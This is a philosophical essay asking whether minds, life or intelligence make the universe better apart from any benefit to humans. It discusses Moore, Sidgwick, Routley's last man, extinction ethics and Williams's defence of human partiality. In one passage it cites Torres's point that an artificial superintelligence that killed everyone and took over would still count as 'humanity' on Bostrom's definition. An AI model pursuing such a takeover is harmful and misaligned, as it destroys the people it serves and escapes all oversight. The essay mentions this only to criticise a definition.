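# Does the value of intelligence in the universe depend on whether humans benefit from it?

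## What the question asks

The question is whether thinking or feeling beings make the universe better by existing, and whether the answer depends in some way on humans. It belongs to ethics, and partly to metaethics, which studies what ethical judgments rest on. Two literatures bear on it. Environmental philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether nature matters for its own sake. Existential ethics, a younger field, studies what would be good or bad, right or wrong, about human extinction. According to *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres 2025), almost nobody in the West before the nineteenth century thought that humans could die out. Most people believed that no kind of creature could go extinct, and Christian doctrine taught that humanity would have a different fate. Philosophers began to explore a range of views systematically only around 2015.

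Suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, and humanity dies out over about 120 years, its last members dying in old age. Long afterwards, other minds build a civilisation. They form friendships, prove theorems, write music, and on the whole enjoy their lives. No human ever gains anything from them. Is anything about their civilisation good?

The extinction in this case is gentle so that the state that follows can be judged separately from the process. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls the process Going Extinct and the state Being Extinct, much as writers on death separate dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that a process full of suffering and early death would be terrible, but people disagree about the state. Those who hold what Torres terms equivalence views find nothing bad in extinction without those harms. Those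 who hold further-loss views think the state could still be a very great loss, even if everyone chose it. Both views concern the absence of humanity. The case also includes other beings, which raises the questions of whether their presence is good and whether it could make up for any loss.

### Three ways of depending on humans

Someone who doubts that the civilisation would be good may say that value "depends on us". That phrase can mean at least three things, and a person can accept any one of them without accepting the others.

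The benefit claim is that things have value only by benefiting humans. McShane's *Reply to Norton* defines anthropocentrism in roughly the same way, as the view that the nonhuman world has value only so far as it serves human interests, directly or indirectly. Indirect benefits can include a great deal. Bryan Norton, the environmental philosopher McShane was answering, counts natural beauty, religious inspiration and even the chance to improve one's own character among the things people get from nature. While people exist, a list this broad can justify protecting almost any species. But it cannot show that the civilisation in the case has value, because no people remain for that civilisation to serve.

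Rejecting the benefit claim requires the idea of final value, the value a thing has for its own sake rather than as a means. A shovel has instrumental value because it is useful for digging. In *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, Callicott tells the story of Edwin Pister, a Californian fisheries biologist who fought to save the Devil's Hole pupfish, a small desert fish. People kept asking Pister what good it was. For years he looked for a use, such as what medicine might learn from the kidneys of a fish that can live in water several times saltier than the sea. Eventually he answered, "What good are you?" Few people think their own worth is only their usefulness, so the reply leads the questioner to accept that a person, at least, has final value. Callicott treats it as a separate question whether a fish, or a composer of another species, has it too.

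Many writers say "intrinsic value" where others say "final value", and the choice usually doesn't affect the argument, though strictly the two can differ. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explain, intrinsic value in G. E. Moore's sense depends only on a thing's internal properties, but several philosophers now hold that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things. *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value* (O'Neill 1992) gives the example of wilderness, which some people value because it bears no mark of human work. That value depends on the absence of humans but not on any use to them. In the same way, a person could value a later civilisation for its own sake partly because it descended from humanity.

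The valuing claim is that nothing has value unless humans value it. Callicott holds a similar view: "value" is a verb before it is a noun, and without subjects to do the valuing, nothing would be valuable. O'Neill shows that it doesn't follow that value ends when humans do, because that inference confuses the source of value with its object. An emotivist, who thinks that a moral judgment expresses an attitude and states no fact, can value rain forests that will exist after human extinction, just as she can care today how her great-grandchildren will live. She can value the civilisation in the case in the same way. The civilisation isn't guaranteed to have value even if values are objective, holding whatever anyone thinks, because the objective truth might be that only human lives count.

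The claim that value needs valuers is also sometimes treated as the claim that value needs humans. O'Neill assumes for the sake of argument that only human persons evaluate things. Callicott points out that Paul Taylor, who defends the moral worth of all living things, equates valuers with humans without argument, and cites the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston's reply that lemurs value their own lives too. A non-human civilisation with composers would also have its own valuers. Getting from the first claim to the second takes an extra premise, and it is hard to see what would support it.

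The final claim, resemblance, is that a future is good to the extent that it contains what humans value, or something like it. Friendship and music would count in a civilisation's favour, but a civilisation that cared only about counting its own bricks might not be good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes two things that a person might want to see continued: mental and physical likeness to people alive now, and the quality of the values that govern the future. If the second is what matters, descendants could become very strange without loss, provided that they changed for the right reasons. The claim also leaves open whether resemblance makes a future good or is only evidence that it is good, given that human values are the ones people know from the inside. If resemblance is only evidence, a civilisation that no human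 could appreciate might be excellent.

An argument that bears on one of these claims may not bear on the others. Imagining a happy universe without people gives a reason to doubt the benefit claim but not the valuing claim, since a human is still imagining that universe and approving of it. A theory about where value comes from bears on the valuing claim but, if O'Neill is right, doesn't show whether the benefit claim is true. Anyone who adds up welfare across human and nonhuman populations has already rejected the benefit claim. Evidence about people's judgments matters most for the resemblance claim, because one has to know what humans value before comparing anything with it.

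### From "good for them" to "we must"

O'Neill uses greenfly to show that a living thing can have a good of its own, which does not depend on human interests or feelings. Mild winters are good for greenfly, and a gardener can know what makes them flourish and still think it right to kill them. We can likewise say what is good for a dictatorship, or for the AIDS virus, without wishing either of them well. What is good for someone or something therefore differs from what is good simpliciter, meaning what makes the world better. The fact that the civilisation is good for its members does not by itself show that the world is better for containing it, although the gap between the two kinds of good looks much narrower for beings who enjoy their lives than for greenfly.

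Philosophers disagree about whether minds with good lives make the universe better. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare, so a happy civilisation is better than an empty universe. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. If nonhuman minds had never existed, there would have been nobody to miss out. A defender of this view can therefore agree that these minds have good lives but deny that a universe containing them is better than an empty one.

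Views also differ on whether individuals have more reason to help their own species. Suppose a human captain has enough medicine for only one of two settlements, one human and one of another intelligent species, and both would suffer equally without it. On an impartial view, she has no more reason to help one than the other. On a species-relative view, she has some extra reason to help the humans because she is human too, and a captain from the other species would have the same kind of reason to help its own. Neither captain needs to believe that their species matters more to the universe, an idea that the philosopher Bernard Williams thought made no sense.

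In *A good exit*, Handfield applies this contrast to human extinction and argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons, but Handfield expects them to reverse with time and favour hastening the end. A person with strong partial reasons can still call the civilisation in the case good, and deny only that its goodness cancels her reasons to care about her own species.

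The civilisation could be good simpliciter without anyone having a duty to bring it about. Another symphony from a gifted composer would be good, but the composer does no wrong by retiring. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of present actions. Their axiological thesis is about how good the options are, and they argue separately for a deontic thesis about what people ought to do. Philosophers disagree about how closely duty is tied to value. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, tied them very closely and thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The tie is much looser in T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. An extinction that placed no involuntary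 burden on living people would then not be wrong, a point that Torres takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns.

### Life, sentience and intelligence

Intelligence is the capacity to reason, learn and pursue goals. It may or may not come with sentience, which is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A chess program beats every human player, but few people think it enjoys winning. A mouse feels pain but cannot prove a theorem. Some living things, such as moss, feel nothing as far as anyone can tell.

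Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status, meaning that it or its interests matter in their own right. Mogensen reports that many take sentience to be both necessary and sufficient. Some think consciousness is enough, even without pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Others would include a being that had preferences but no experience. A minority, the biocentrists, extend moral status to organisms with no mental life. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) treats life and wellbeing as separate things that may have value for their own sake, whether natural or artificial.

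Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves, so for them intelligence without feeling can only be useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, most philosophers who have written on the subject think that something besides pleasure has intrinsic value. Knowledge may be an example, but it is far from obvious that a machine with no inner life could have the kind of knowledge they value.

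Artificial minds that feel are still a serious possibility. Greaves and MacAskill point out that leading theories in the philosophy of mind support the idea that consciousness is not essentially biological. But this doesn't show that any particular intelligent machine can feel.

### Two meanings of human extinction

Most people understand human extinction in the narrow sense, which is that no *Homo sapiens* remain. In the broad sense, it also requires that humanity has no surviving descendants of comparable moral status, which could be another species or non-biological.

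Torres describes two versions of the broader usage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status. If octopuses evolved into a technological species after humans had gone, they would meet Bostrom's definition but not Greaves and MacAskill's, because they would not be descended from humans. Bostrom's definition also requires intelligence but not sentience. Torres concludes that an artificial superintelligence that killed everyone and took over would count as humanity, so "human extinction" would not have occurred.

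Suppose that Ana and Ben both sign a petition to prevent human extinction, but they understand "human" differently. Ana means *Homo sapiens*, while Ben means humanity in a broad sense that can include successors of another kind. An engineer then proposes to build wise and happy artificial successors and let the population of *Homo sapiens* dwindle to nothing. Ana sees this as the extinction she signed against, but Ben sees it as humanity continuing in another form and may even want to help.

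Torres goes further and calls such replacement views "pro-extinctionist" on the narrow meaning. The label fits Ben if he wants *Homo sapiens* replaced, but it does not fit everyone who uses the broad definition. Greaves and MacAskill introduce theirs in a footnote to an estimate of how many lives the future may hold, and one can count artificial descendants in a total without wanting anyone to disappear.

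Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity, in *‘Humanity’*, requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She rejects both the purely biological definition and the ones that leave out biology. If a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, *Homo sapiens* would survive, but she thinks humanity would end. She thinks it would also end if machines replaced humans, even if the machines flourished and continued human science and culture. On her account, intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction. Bostrom takes nearly the opposite view, that a species that changed itself beyond biological recognition might have done something very desirable.

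### Four futures

Much of the disagreement comes down to how people rank four possible futures.

- **Empty.** Humans end peacefully and no minds of any kind remain or arise. Plants and microbes may survive, a detail that matters mainly to a biocentrist.
- **Human.** Humans continue, and their lives are on the whole worth living.
- **Other.** Humans end peacefully and other sentient minds flourish, as in the case of the childless generations. No human benefits.
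- **Silent.** Humans end peacefully and capable machines carry on. They calculate, build and spread to other planets, and none of them experiences anything.

Whether humanity survives in each future depends on the definition:

| Future | *Homo sapiens* only | Greaves and MacAskill | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | No | No |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other | No | Yes, if the minds descend from humans and have comparable moral status | Yes, if the minds originated on Earth |
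| Silent | No | Only if descendants without experience can have comparable moral status | Yes, if the machines count as life |

Someone who accepts the benefit claim has no reason to prefer Other to Empty, since neither benefits any human. If lives in Human and Other go equally well, a preference for Human must rest on something else, such as loyalty to one's own kind or a belief that human ways of living are better. Other and Silent could look identical from outside, with the same cities and libraries. If only sentient beings matter, the two differ in value only because Silent has no one to enjoy it. But some people think that preferences without experience are enough for moral status, and on that view Silent might contain many beings whose interests count.

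## Imagined universes without humans

Most philosophers decide whether Other is better than Empty by first imagining both. G. E. Moore developed this into a procedure, the method of isolation. To test whether something has intrinsic value, we imagine that it is the only thing in the universe and ask whether its existence is good. To compare the value of two things, we imagine each alone. An ordinary forest supplies timber, cools the air and pleases walkers, and someone who calls it good may be thinking of these benefits. If the forest were all that existed, nobody would be there to benefit, so any value it still had could not come from its usefulness.

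The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) explains that judging a thing in isolation suits Moore's view that only internal properties count towards final value, because an isolated thing has no outside relations to influence the judgment. For the same reason, this method can't detect any final value that a civilisation has through its descent from humanity.

### Two worlds that nobody sees

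Moore used the comparative version of the test in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) to attack a claim by Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick had written that no one would think it rational to aim at producing natural beauty "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He allowed that an artist can work without thinking about the audience, but he expected people to agree, on reflection, that beauty is worth seeking only to the extent that it contributes to happiness or to the excellence of human life.

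Moore replies by imagining two worlds. One is as beautiful as the reader can make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in such good proportion that nothing jars. The other is "simply one heap of filth". No human has ever lived in either world, and none could ever live in or see one. Moore still thinks it is better that the beautiful world should exist. He thinks anyone who could produce either world, and could achieve nothing more valuable, would have a positive duty to produce the beautiful one. He admits that the case is extreme, but Sidgwick's principle allows no exceptions, so it fails if unseen beauty is ever even slightly better than unseen ugliness.

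Sidgwick's position is less centred on humans than this exchange suggests. In the passage that Moore quotes, Sidgwick says that nothing seems good out of relation to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He notes that most utilitarians include the pleasure of animals in the happiness people ought to promote. He sets aside "extra-human intelligences" only because nobody could yet study scientifically how human actions affect them, and he never says that their happiness would be worthless. A follower of Sidgwick can agree with him that value requires minds without thinking that the minds have to be human, and could easily prefer a universe of happy aliens to an empty one.

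Moore's wording excludes only human beings from his two worlds, so the beautiful one could contain a deer. Readers usually take both worlds to be mindless, and on that reading he later lost confidence in his judgment. Later in the same book, in *The Ideal*, he calls the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. By 1912, as Lamb records in *The Last Man* (2018), he thought that apparently nothing could be an intrinsic good unless it contained both feeling and some other form of consciousness. In 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having some experience. This brought him close to Sidgwick's view of minds, though "somebody" could still be nonhuman, such as a deer or an alien.

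### The last man and the two planets

In 1973 the New Zealand philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) imagined the last man alive after the collapse of civilisation killing every animal and plant he can reach. We can suppose that he does it painlessly. Routley used the case to challenge a principle he found at the core of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish so long as they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The principle permits the killing, because there are no other people to harm and the animals feel no pain. Routley thought the killing was obviously wrong and concluded that the principle was false.

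Later writers have often drawn more from the case than that. Lamb points out that Routley's 1973 paper never mentions intrinsic value. The paper says that a better ethic will supply "environmental grounds" for judging acts, but it does not specify what those grounds are. Routley even considered forbidding acts that would harm people if there were people around, an amendment that requires no value in nature at all. Poisoning a river would then be wrong even if nobody will ever swim in it, because it would harm anyone who did. He thought this a poor beginning and said little about why. One problem is that the wrongness of killing the last whale would depend on what the whale might have done for a hypothetical visitor.

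The wrongness of destroying something also shows that it has value less directly than it seems to. In a passage that Lamb quotes, the philosopher H. J. McCloskey suggests that the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting without owing the painting anything. If so, the last man can do wrong by destroying a forest even though the forest has no rights. But something must still explain the duty, and the forest's value is an obvious candidate.

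In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, Sivula (2022) replaces the act with an omission, which has the advantage that nobody kills anything. The last person alive knows that all life on Earth will die out painlessly after her death. She could save some fragments of it by giving up a fair part of her time and resources, but she decides not to. Sivula expects most people to think that she does wrong, and infers that a world with life is better than one without it, a premise he needs for his argument about seeding other planets. However, she has not obviously done wrong by refusing the sacrifice, even if making it would have been admirable, so the case supports a claim about value better than a claim about duty.

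The astrobiologist Charles Cockell compares two planets, one with life and one without, and leaves out the last days of humanity. He asks which planet you would create if you had to create one, and which you would destroy if both existed and you had to destroy one. According to Sivula, Cockell thinks that most people would create the living planet and destroy the lifeless one, and he takes this to suggest that living planets are more valuable. This conclusion is comparative, so it is compatible with Holmes Rolston's view that a lifeless planet such as Jupiter also deserves respect. Asking about both creation and destruction helps because people often think it worse to destroy a thing than to fail to make it. Someone who favours the living planet both times is probably comparing the planets and not just reacting to the act.

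None of this shows what makes the living planet better. The phrase "a planet with life" may bring to mind a forest with deer, which combines life, feeling, some intelligence, beauty and variety.

### Taking the features apart

The future called Silent has intelligence but no feeling. Nick Bostrom describes something like it in *Superintelligence* (2014), a society of economic and technological wonders in which nobody is conscious, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. Silent and Other both have hospitals, but a successful treatment gives a patient relief in Other, while in Silent it lowers a machine's damage reading. If the machines' work is equally clever in both futures, and Other still seems much better, the difference must come from feeling.

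Comparing Silent with Empty tests whether intelligence has any value on its own, and opinions here are less settled. People who think preferences matter even without experience could find a great deal of value in Silent. Anyone who agrees with Moore's 1903 view should also rank Silent slightly above Empty if the machines build beautiful things. But someone who finds nothing good in unseen mountains will probably find nothing good in a symphony that machines play with nobody to hear it.

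Even if intelligence alone is worth nothing, it might add a great deal of value to a world that has feeling in it. According to Moore's principle of organic unities, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values that its parts would have alone. A life that combines pleasant experience with reasoning may therefore be worth much more than the pleasant experience alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore used this principle against Sidgwick, who had argued that pleasure must be the only ultimate good because a world without it would have no value. Moore answered that pleasure might be necessary for any value at all, but that love and the awareness of beauty added to the value once pleasure was present. So if Silent is worthless, that would show that minds must feel in order to matter, but not that feeling is all that matters about them.

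Sentience without much intelligence is easier to picture. A planet's warm, shallow seas could be home to placid animals that graze on weed. They would have no predators, never go hungry, and barely be able to reason. A hedonist would say this planet is better than bare rock, but someone with a person-affecting view can disagree.

In another version of this world, a parasite keeps the animals in severe pain from birth to death. Few people would deny that this planet is worse than bare rock. Many with person-affecting views would agree, since the pain is bad for the animals that exist there. No human is harmed or upset by it, or will ever find out. Of all the imagined worlds, this one counts most strongly against the benefit claim, and the objection doesn't depend on any view about beauty, trees or the last man's conduct.

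A planet covered in moss might have life without feeling or thought. Owe and colleagues describe two reasons to think such organisms matter. Paul Taylor holds that every living thing has an innate inclination to continue, expand and enhance itself, and Rolston holds that an organism values its own life and form without conscious thought. Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), goes further and treats the capacity to have purposes, which he finds throughout living nature, as good in itself.

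Two changes to the moss planet help show whether people value the life on it. The first replaces the moss with crystals that grow and branch into equally intricate patterns. If the crystal planet seems just as good, people probably value complexity or beauty. The second keeps the moss but has the planet's star explode next week, so that nothing can ever evolve from it. If the planet now seems hardly better than bare rock, the moss mattered mainly because animals might have evolved from it. Someone who still prefers the moss to the crystals, even when the moss has only a week left, is a biocentrist. Anyone who doesn't has a reason to doubt that Cockell's planets show that life itself is valuable.

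### Goods that need intelligence

The grazing animals have no science, no music and no morality. If Other contained exactly as much pleasure as their planet, would its science, music and morality make it better?

Moore thought that being right about the world could make a large difference to how good a universe is. In *The Ideal* he imagines a universe that consists of one person, who forever enjoys beautiful scenery and admirable company but is wrong to believe they are real. Moore judges this universe greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and the friends exist, partly because the second has more good things in it and partly because he thinks the false belief itself makes the first one worse. If he is right, minds that understand their surroundings can have something valuable that contented grazing animals lack. That value still depends on a life being lived, though. In 1903 Moore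 gave knowledge by itself little or no value and thought it important mainly as part of appreciating something real. On that view, a vast database that nobody reads would have little or no value.

A similar question applies to art. In 1974 the philosopher Stanley Benn imagined that the human species and any other persons were certain to perish next Christmas Day. He thought people who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works perished at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. If few do, the value that art adds to a universe lies mostly in making and enjoying it, which composers of another species can also do.

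In *Cosmocultural Evolution*, Lupisella defines culture as the collective expression of what is valuable to sufficiently complex agents, and suggests that a universe acquires meaning, ethics and aesthetics when such agents arise in it. In the weaker version of this idea, the change matters mainly to the agents, while in the stronger version, culture might eventually influence how the whole universe develops. Lupisella greatly admires human culture, but he allows that culture may have arisen elsewhere, and his definition does not exclude other species.

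Moral agency is the capacity to act on judgments of right and wrong. Jonas argues that beings who can take responsibility have a duty to make sure that such beings go on existing. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), adds an argument from cosmic significance. If humans are the only moral agents who will ever arise, only they could ever shape the universe out of concern for what is right. On the planet with the parasite, the animals can suffer from it but can't understand it or decide to rid the others of it, so if there were no moral agents anywhere, the suffering would end only by luck.

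That is a strong reason to want moral agents to exist, but much of it concerns their usefulness. If we apply the method of isolation and imagine the agents with nobody to rescue and nothing to repair, it is much less clear how good their agency is. Agents can also use their understanding to breed parasites. Jonas's argument comes closer to giving responsibility a value of its own, though it may not persuade someone who doesn't already find responsibility valuable.

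Neither argument requires the agents to be human. Jonas and Ord write about humanity because no other full moral agents are known. Owe and colleagues cite research that attributes fairness, empathy and reciprocity to some animals. They also cite a suggestion that any intelligent extraterrestrials would probably be better at moral reasoning than humans, because humans are a very young species on an astronomical timescale. In Other, the new civilisation could look after the universe as well as humans could have, so Ord's argument gives a reason to avoid Empty but, as it stands, no reason to prefer Human to Other.

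Ord's argument also relies on rarity, which the method of isolation cannot measure. Cockell, in *The ethical relevance of earth-like extrasolar planets*, similarly suggests that discovering many lifeless planets might intensify the value of life on Earth. A thing is rare only in relation to what else exists. Anything imagined alone in a universe is unique, and a reader cannot tell how much of its apparent value comes from being unique.

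In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant writes that without rational beings the whole of creation would be a mere waste, existing in vain and without a final purpose. His phrase is "human beings", but he explains in the same sentence that he means rational beings in general. He also denies that creation needs humans as spectators, or that their happiness could supply its purpose. In his view, a good will gives a rational being absolute worth, and any being that can act on the moral law can have one. Kant took other rational beings seriously, and as a young man he wrote at some length about the inhabitants of other planets. By his standard, Other would not be a waste. Silent might not be one either if its machines could recognise a duty and act on it, but machines that only calculated would not be enough.

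On Kant's view, a universe with only the grazing animals in it would be a waste, whether or not they had the parasite. That is hard to accept as a complete account of value, since the parasite makes such an obvious difference. Kant may be better read as describing what could give a universe a point, which leaves room for other things to make it better or worse.

Diversity is a less familiar candidate for intrinsic value. It can exist without intelligence, but intelligent beings add languages, cuisines and theories to the variety in nature. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, adapt Moore's test to it. They imagine that the universe is about to dissolve into nothing, except for one indestructible capsule that humanity can fill but nobody will ever open. They would rather send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. But these objects would be the last relics of human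 civilisation, and their value might come from that connection, just as the value of Napoleon's hat comes from Napoleon. So Baum and Owe replace them with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, about which they know only that the three are different, and let a random process fill the capsule. They still hope that it will contain one of each.

Even so, they don't think diversity matters very much. They imagine a genie that will rearrange the entire cosmos in whatever way is morally best. If some pattern of atoms produces the most wellbeing, the genie might have to repeat it everywhere. One of the pair would accept that repetition and use diversity only to break ties. The other would give up some wellbeing for variety, but not much. Their view favours a universe with both humans and other minds over one with twice as many humans, if everything else is equal. It gives no reason to prefer that a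 lone civilisation be human.

### How far to trust the cases

When Moore asks his reader to picture a sunset without any observers, the reader still pictures it from somewhere, in colours that human eyes can see. Perhaps the reader is judging the view to be good, rather than the sunset itself. *The Modal Last Man* (2011) reports Routley's answer that a thing can have value without a valuer, or at least without an actual one. O'Neill's distinction between the source of value and its object suggests the same. Both replies show that unseen beauty could be valuable, but not that Moore's reader is responding to the beauty rather than to the pleasure of imagining it.

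A better precaution is to imagine things that offer nothing to enjoy. Baum and Owe do this with the blargh and its companions, but they are left with a faint preference about objects they know almost nothing about. The imagined spectator is a serious problem for Moore's worlds and for the moss, but a much smaller one for worlds whose inhabitants have feelings. An animal's pain is bad even if no visitor observes it, and the composers in Other can hear their own music.

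Another doubt about the last man example is that people may be reacting to his character, since he seems to kill for fun. Callicott's 1979 retelling made this problem worse by having the last generation destroy all life out of bitterness. Lamb objects that Routley had already described a last generation with ordinary motives. These people know that radiation has left them unable to have children. They humanely kill the wild animals, empty the seas of fish, farm all the arable land and turn the remaining forests into quarries and plantations. They may do this to meet reasonable needs, or just to keep busy so that they worry less about extinction. Routley thinks they still behave badly. Lamb adds that this version, unlike the last man example, lets us consider whether the value of the animals and forests outweighs some real benefit to people.

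The verdict is less certain, though, when the last people have better motives. If they clear a forest because they are hungry, many would forgive them. A case without people avoids the question of motives. Suppose that an asteroid heads for Earth the day after the last human dies of old age. It may kill every animal and plant, or it may miss. Someone who hopes that it misses can't be judging anyone's character. Guilt may also influence people's answers, since they may want to save nature only because humans have damaged it. Sivula responds with the example of an island of rare plants and animals that lava is about to cover. Humans did not cause the eruption, but he thinks many people would still be eager to save some of the plants and animals.

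Very large or very strange worlds are harder to judge. Baum and Owe imagine a box that makes anything placed inside it as diverse as possible and changes nothing else. They feel drawn both to the view that more diversity is always better and to the view that a moderate amount is best. They favour more diversity, partly because they suspect that a moderate amount appeals only to minds that can't grasp so much complexity. That may be true, but a mind that can't grasp the complexity is also in a poor position to approve of it. Alien minds present the opposite danger, because people can easily like a civilisation for its friendships and music, which are human pleasures in an unfamiliar setting. If its greatest goods were things that no human could recognise, imagination would be little help in judging them.

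Readers who imagine a herd of healthy deer when they choose Cockell's living planet may be approving of something that rarely exists. Sivula quotes the philosopher Oscar Horta, who argues that most animals die before adulthood and that their lives mostly contain little more than suffering.

In 1975, the philosopher Don Mannison raised a more general objection to Routley's case. He asked what anyone could say to a person who considers the last man and sees nothing wrong. A survey might show that most people disagree with that person, but Mannison wanted to know what makes the majority right. Baum and Owe answer a similar objection to the value of diversity by pointing out that it would apply to any claim about intrinsic value, and therefore to much of moral philosophy. This is a fair reply to someone who trusts intuitions elsewhere, but it doesn't make all intuitions equally reliable. There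 is much better reason to trust the judgment that unseen agony is bad than the judgment that three different unknown objects are better than three identical ones.

### What an anthropocentrist can still say

Norton's broad list of human benefits can't explain why the planet with the parasite would be worse than bare rock, because no humans exist to receive those benefits. Anyone who thinks the planet is worse has to reject the claim that value depends on benefit to humans.

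An anthropocentrist could adopt something like Routley's amendment and say that the planet is bad because humans would be horrified if they saw it. This abandons the benefit claim for a version of the valuing claim, which imagined cases can't refute. But the explanation is odd, because humans would be horrified that the animals are in pain, which suggests that the pain was bad before anyone saw it.

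The cases are less decisive about whether happy minds make a universe better. Someone can agree that the animals' agony is bad but deny that their contentment, without the parasite, would be better than bare rock. Many people find that denial strange when they picture Other beside Empty. A defender of the person-affecting view can explain this reaction by saying that when we picture the composers and their friends, we feel sorry for them at the thought of their not existing, although in Empty there is nobody to feel sorry for.

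## Whether anything matters from outside the human point of view

Every judgment so far about the composers, the grazing animals and the last man has come from a human being. Someone who prefers Other to Empty may be responding to a fact that would hold even if no human had ever thought about it. Or there may be no such fact, and her preference may only reflect what people like her care about. In that case, humans may seem to become the measure of everything again, and it may seem to make no sense to call a universe without them good.

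### Sidgwick's point of view of the universe

Henry Sidgwick is the classic defender of the first possibility. His argument in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) starts with a single life. A sensible person thinks of her good as a whole, with parts at different times, so she doesn't prefer a small pleasure today to a much larger one next year merely because it comes sooner. Sidgwick then applies the same reasoning to different people. The good of one individual, he writes, matters no more than the good of another "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there is reason to expect more good in one case than in the other. He adds that a rational being ought to aim at good in general and not just at some part of it. I should therefore care about a stranger's good as much as my own, unless hers is smaller, less certain or harder for me to bring about.

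Sidgwick's "point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe" is a metaphor for considering everyone's good without favouring anybody's. He added "if I may say so" to warn readers that the universe has no actual opinions. Even if it had some, they might be wrong. An essay from the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) imagines that the universe favours a bigger planet on which nothing can live, and suggests that this preference could be as misguided as any human one.

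Sidgwick combines impartiality, the claim that equal goods count equally whoever has them, with realism, the view that some things are good or bad whoever judges them, and even if nobody does. A realist can say that a prehistoric mammal's agony was bad at the time, although no creature then alive could have called it bad. In *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, an interview by Walker, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer counted Kant, Sidgwick and Derek Parfit among those who think that reasons for action are objective, and David Hume, J. L. Mackie and A. J. Ayer among those who disagree.

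If Sidgwick is right about both, the happiness of the composers in Other matters as much as equal human happiness, and a human who denies this is mistaken.

### A test that nobody set

Bernard Williams spent much of his career attacking this way of thinking. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams (2009) objects that Sidgwick's standpoint requires people to detach from the commitments that make them who they are. His best-known discussion of humanity's place in ethics is *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture from late in his life that was published after his death in 2003.

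Williams begins with Renaissance writers in the tradition of Petrarch, who praised human beings as the most splendid part of creation. Luther thought humans wretched and fallen, but he also thought their fall was a central concern of God's. Both assumed that humans have some definite importance in the scheme of things. Williams notices the same assumption in people who look at the night sky and conclude that humans hardly matter. They still think the cosmos has a scale of importance, and they put humanity near the bottom of it. He suspects that Bertrand Russell was doing this when he wrote about the tiny Earth and the pitiless expanses around it.

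Williams argues that calling human life insignificant to the universe confuses failing a test of cosmic significance with there being no such test. If the universe has no scale of importance, human life can't rank high or low on one, and human activities can matter or fail to matter only from the human point of view.

Singer disagrees with Williams about a great deal, but he also thinks that nothing so bleak follows from the size of the universe. In a column in Common Dreams (2009), he points out that Russell wasn't a nihilist either. After the Second World War, Russell devoted most of his political energy to nuclear disarmament, which would have made little sense if he thought the end of life on Earth didn't matter.

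Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, agrees that size is irrelevant but thinks Williams dismisses the cosmic standpoint too quickly. If science had ruled out objective value, it would have done so however small the universe was. So people who feel small under the stars are probably asking how much humanity matters once they take everything else into account, not whether value is objective. Kahane says this question is about scope, meaning how much one considers, whereas the dispute between realists and their opponents is about the source of value, so a person can consider the whole universe without supposing that it has a view of its own.

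Kahane also separates significance from value. A stain on your suit is still as much of a nuisance when you witness a terrible accident, but it stops being worth your attention. Similarly, discovering a million other civilisations wouldn't change the intrinsic value of human lives, but it would make humanity a much smaller part of what matters. If there are no others, Kahane argues, life on Earth may contain all the value there is, which would make humanity immensely important. But he adds that it isn't especially important for such beings to be human, so his argument, like Ord's, favours Other over Empty but not Human over Other.

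Another of his objections is harder for Williams to answer. Williams says that there is no cosmic scale but that things can still matter to us, and he thinks this is enough to make them valuable. Whether he is right depends on what "valuable" means. Mackie thought that people who call something valuable are claiming that it has objective value. If so, and nothing has objective value, then nothing is valuable, however much we care about it. Williams needs a different account of what the word means. Several are available, but he can't derive one from the absence of a cosmic scale alone.

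### Why "it's a human being" can be a reason

Williams next considers the special treatment that people give human beings, such as speaking of human rights and doing things for humans that they wouldn't do for sheep. Some critics suspect that this treatment relies on the old belief in humanity's absolute importance. Williams replies that it need only express the fact that humans are more important to us.

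Critics may object that defending a preference for humans by saying "he's one of us" sounds like something a racist would say. Singer made the word "speciesism" famous for this kind of bias, and people now make the same charge in disputes about artificial minds. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, he describes the tendency to discount the interests of sentient animals merely because they aren't human as parallel, in important respects, to the biases behind racism and sexism.

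Williams answers with the example of a burning building. People told only that human beings are trapped inside send all the help they can, without first asking how intelligent the occupants are. Racists and sexists, when asked for a justification, have usually offered a further reason, such as the supposed intellectual weakness of black people or women. Those reasons were false, and they served to protect an unjust system. Williams thinks that with human beings there is usually no further reason beyond the fact that somebody is human.

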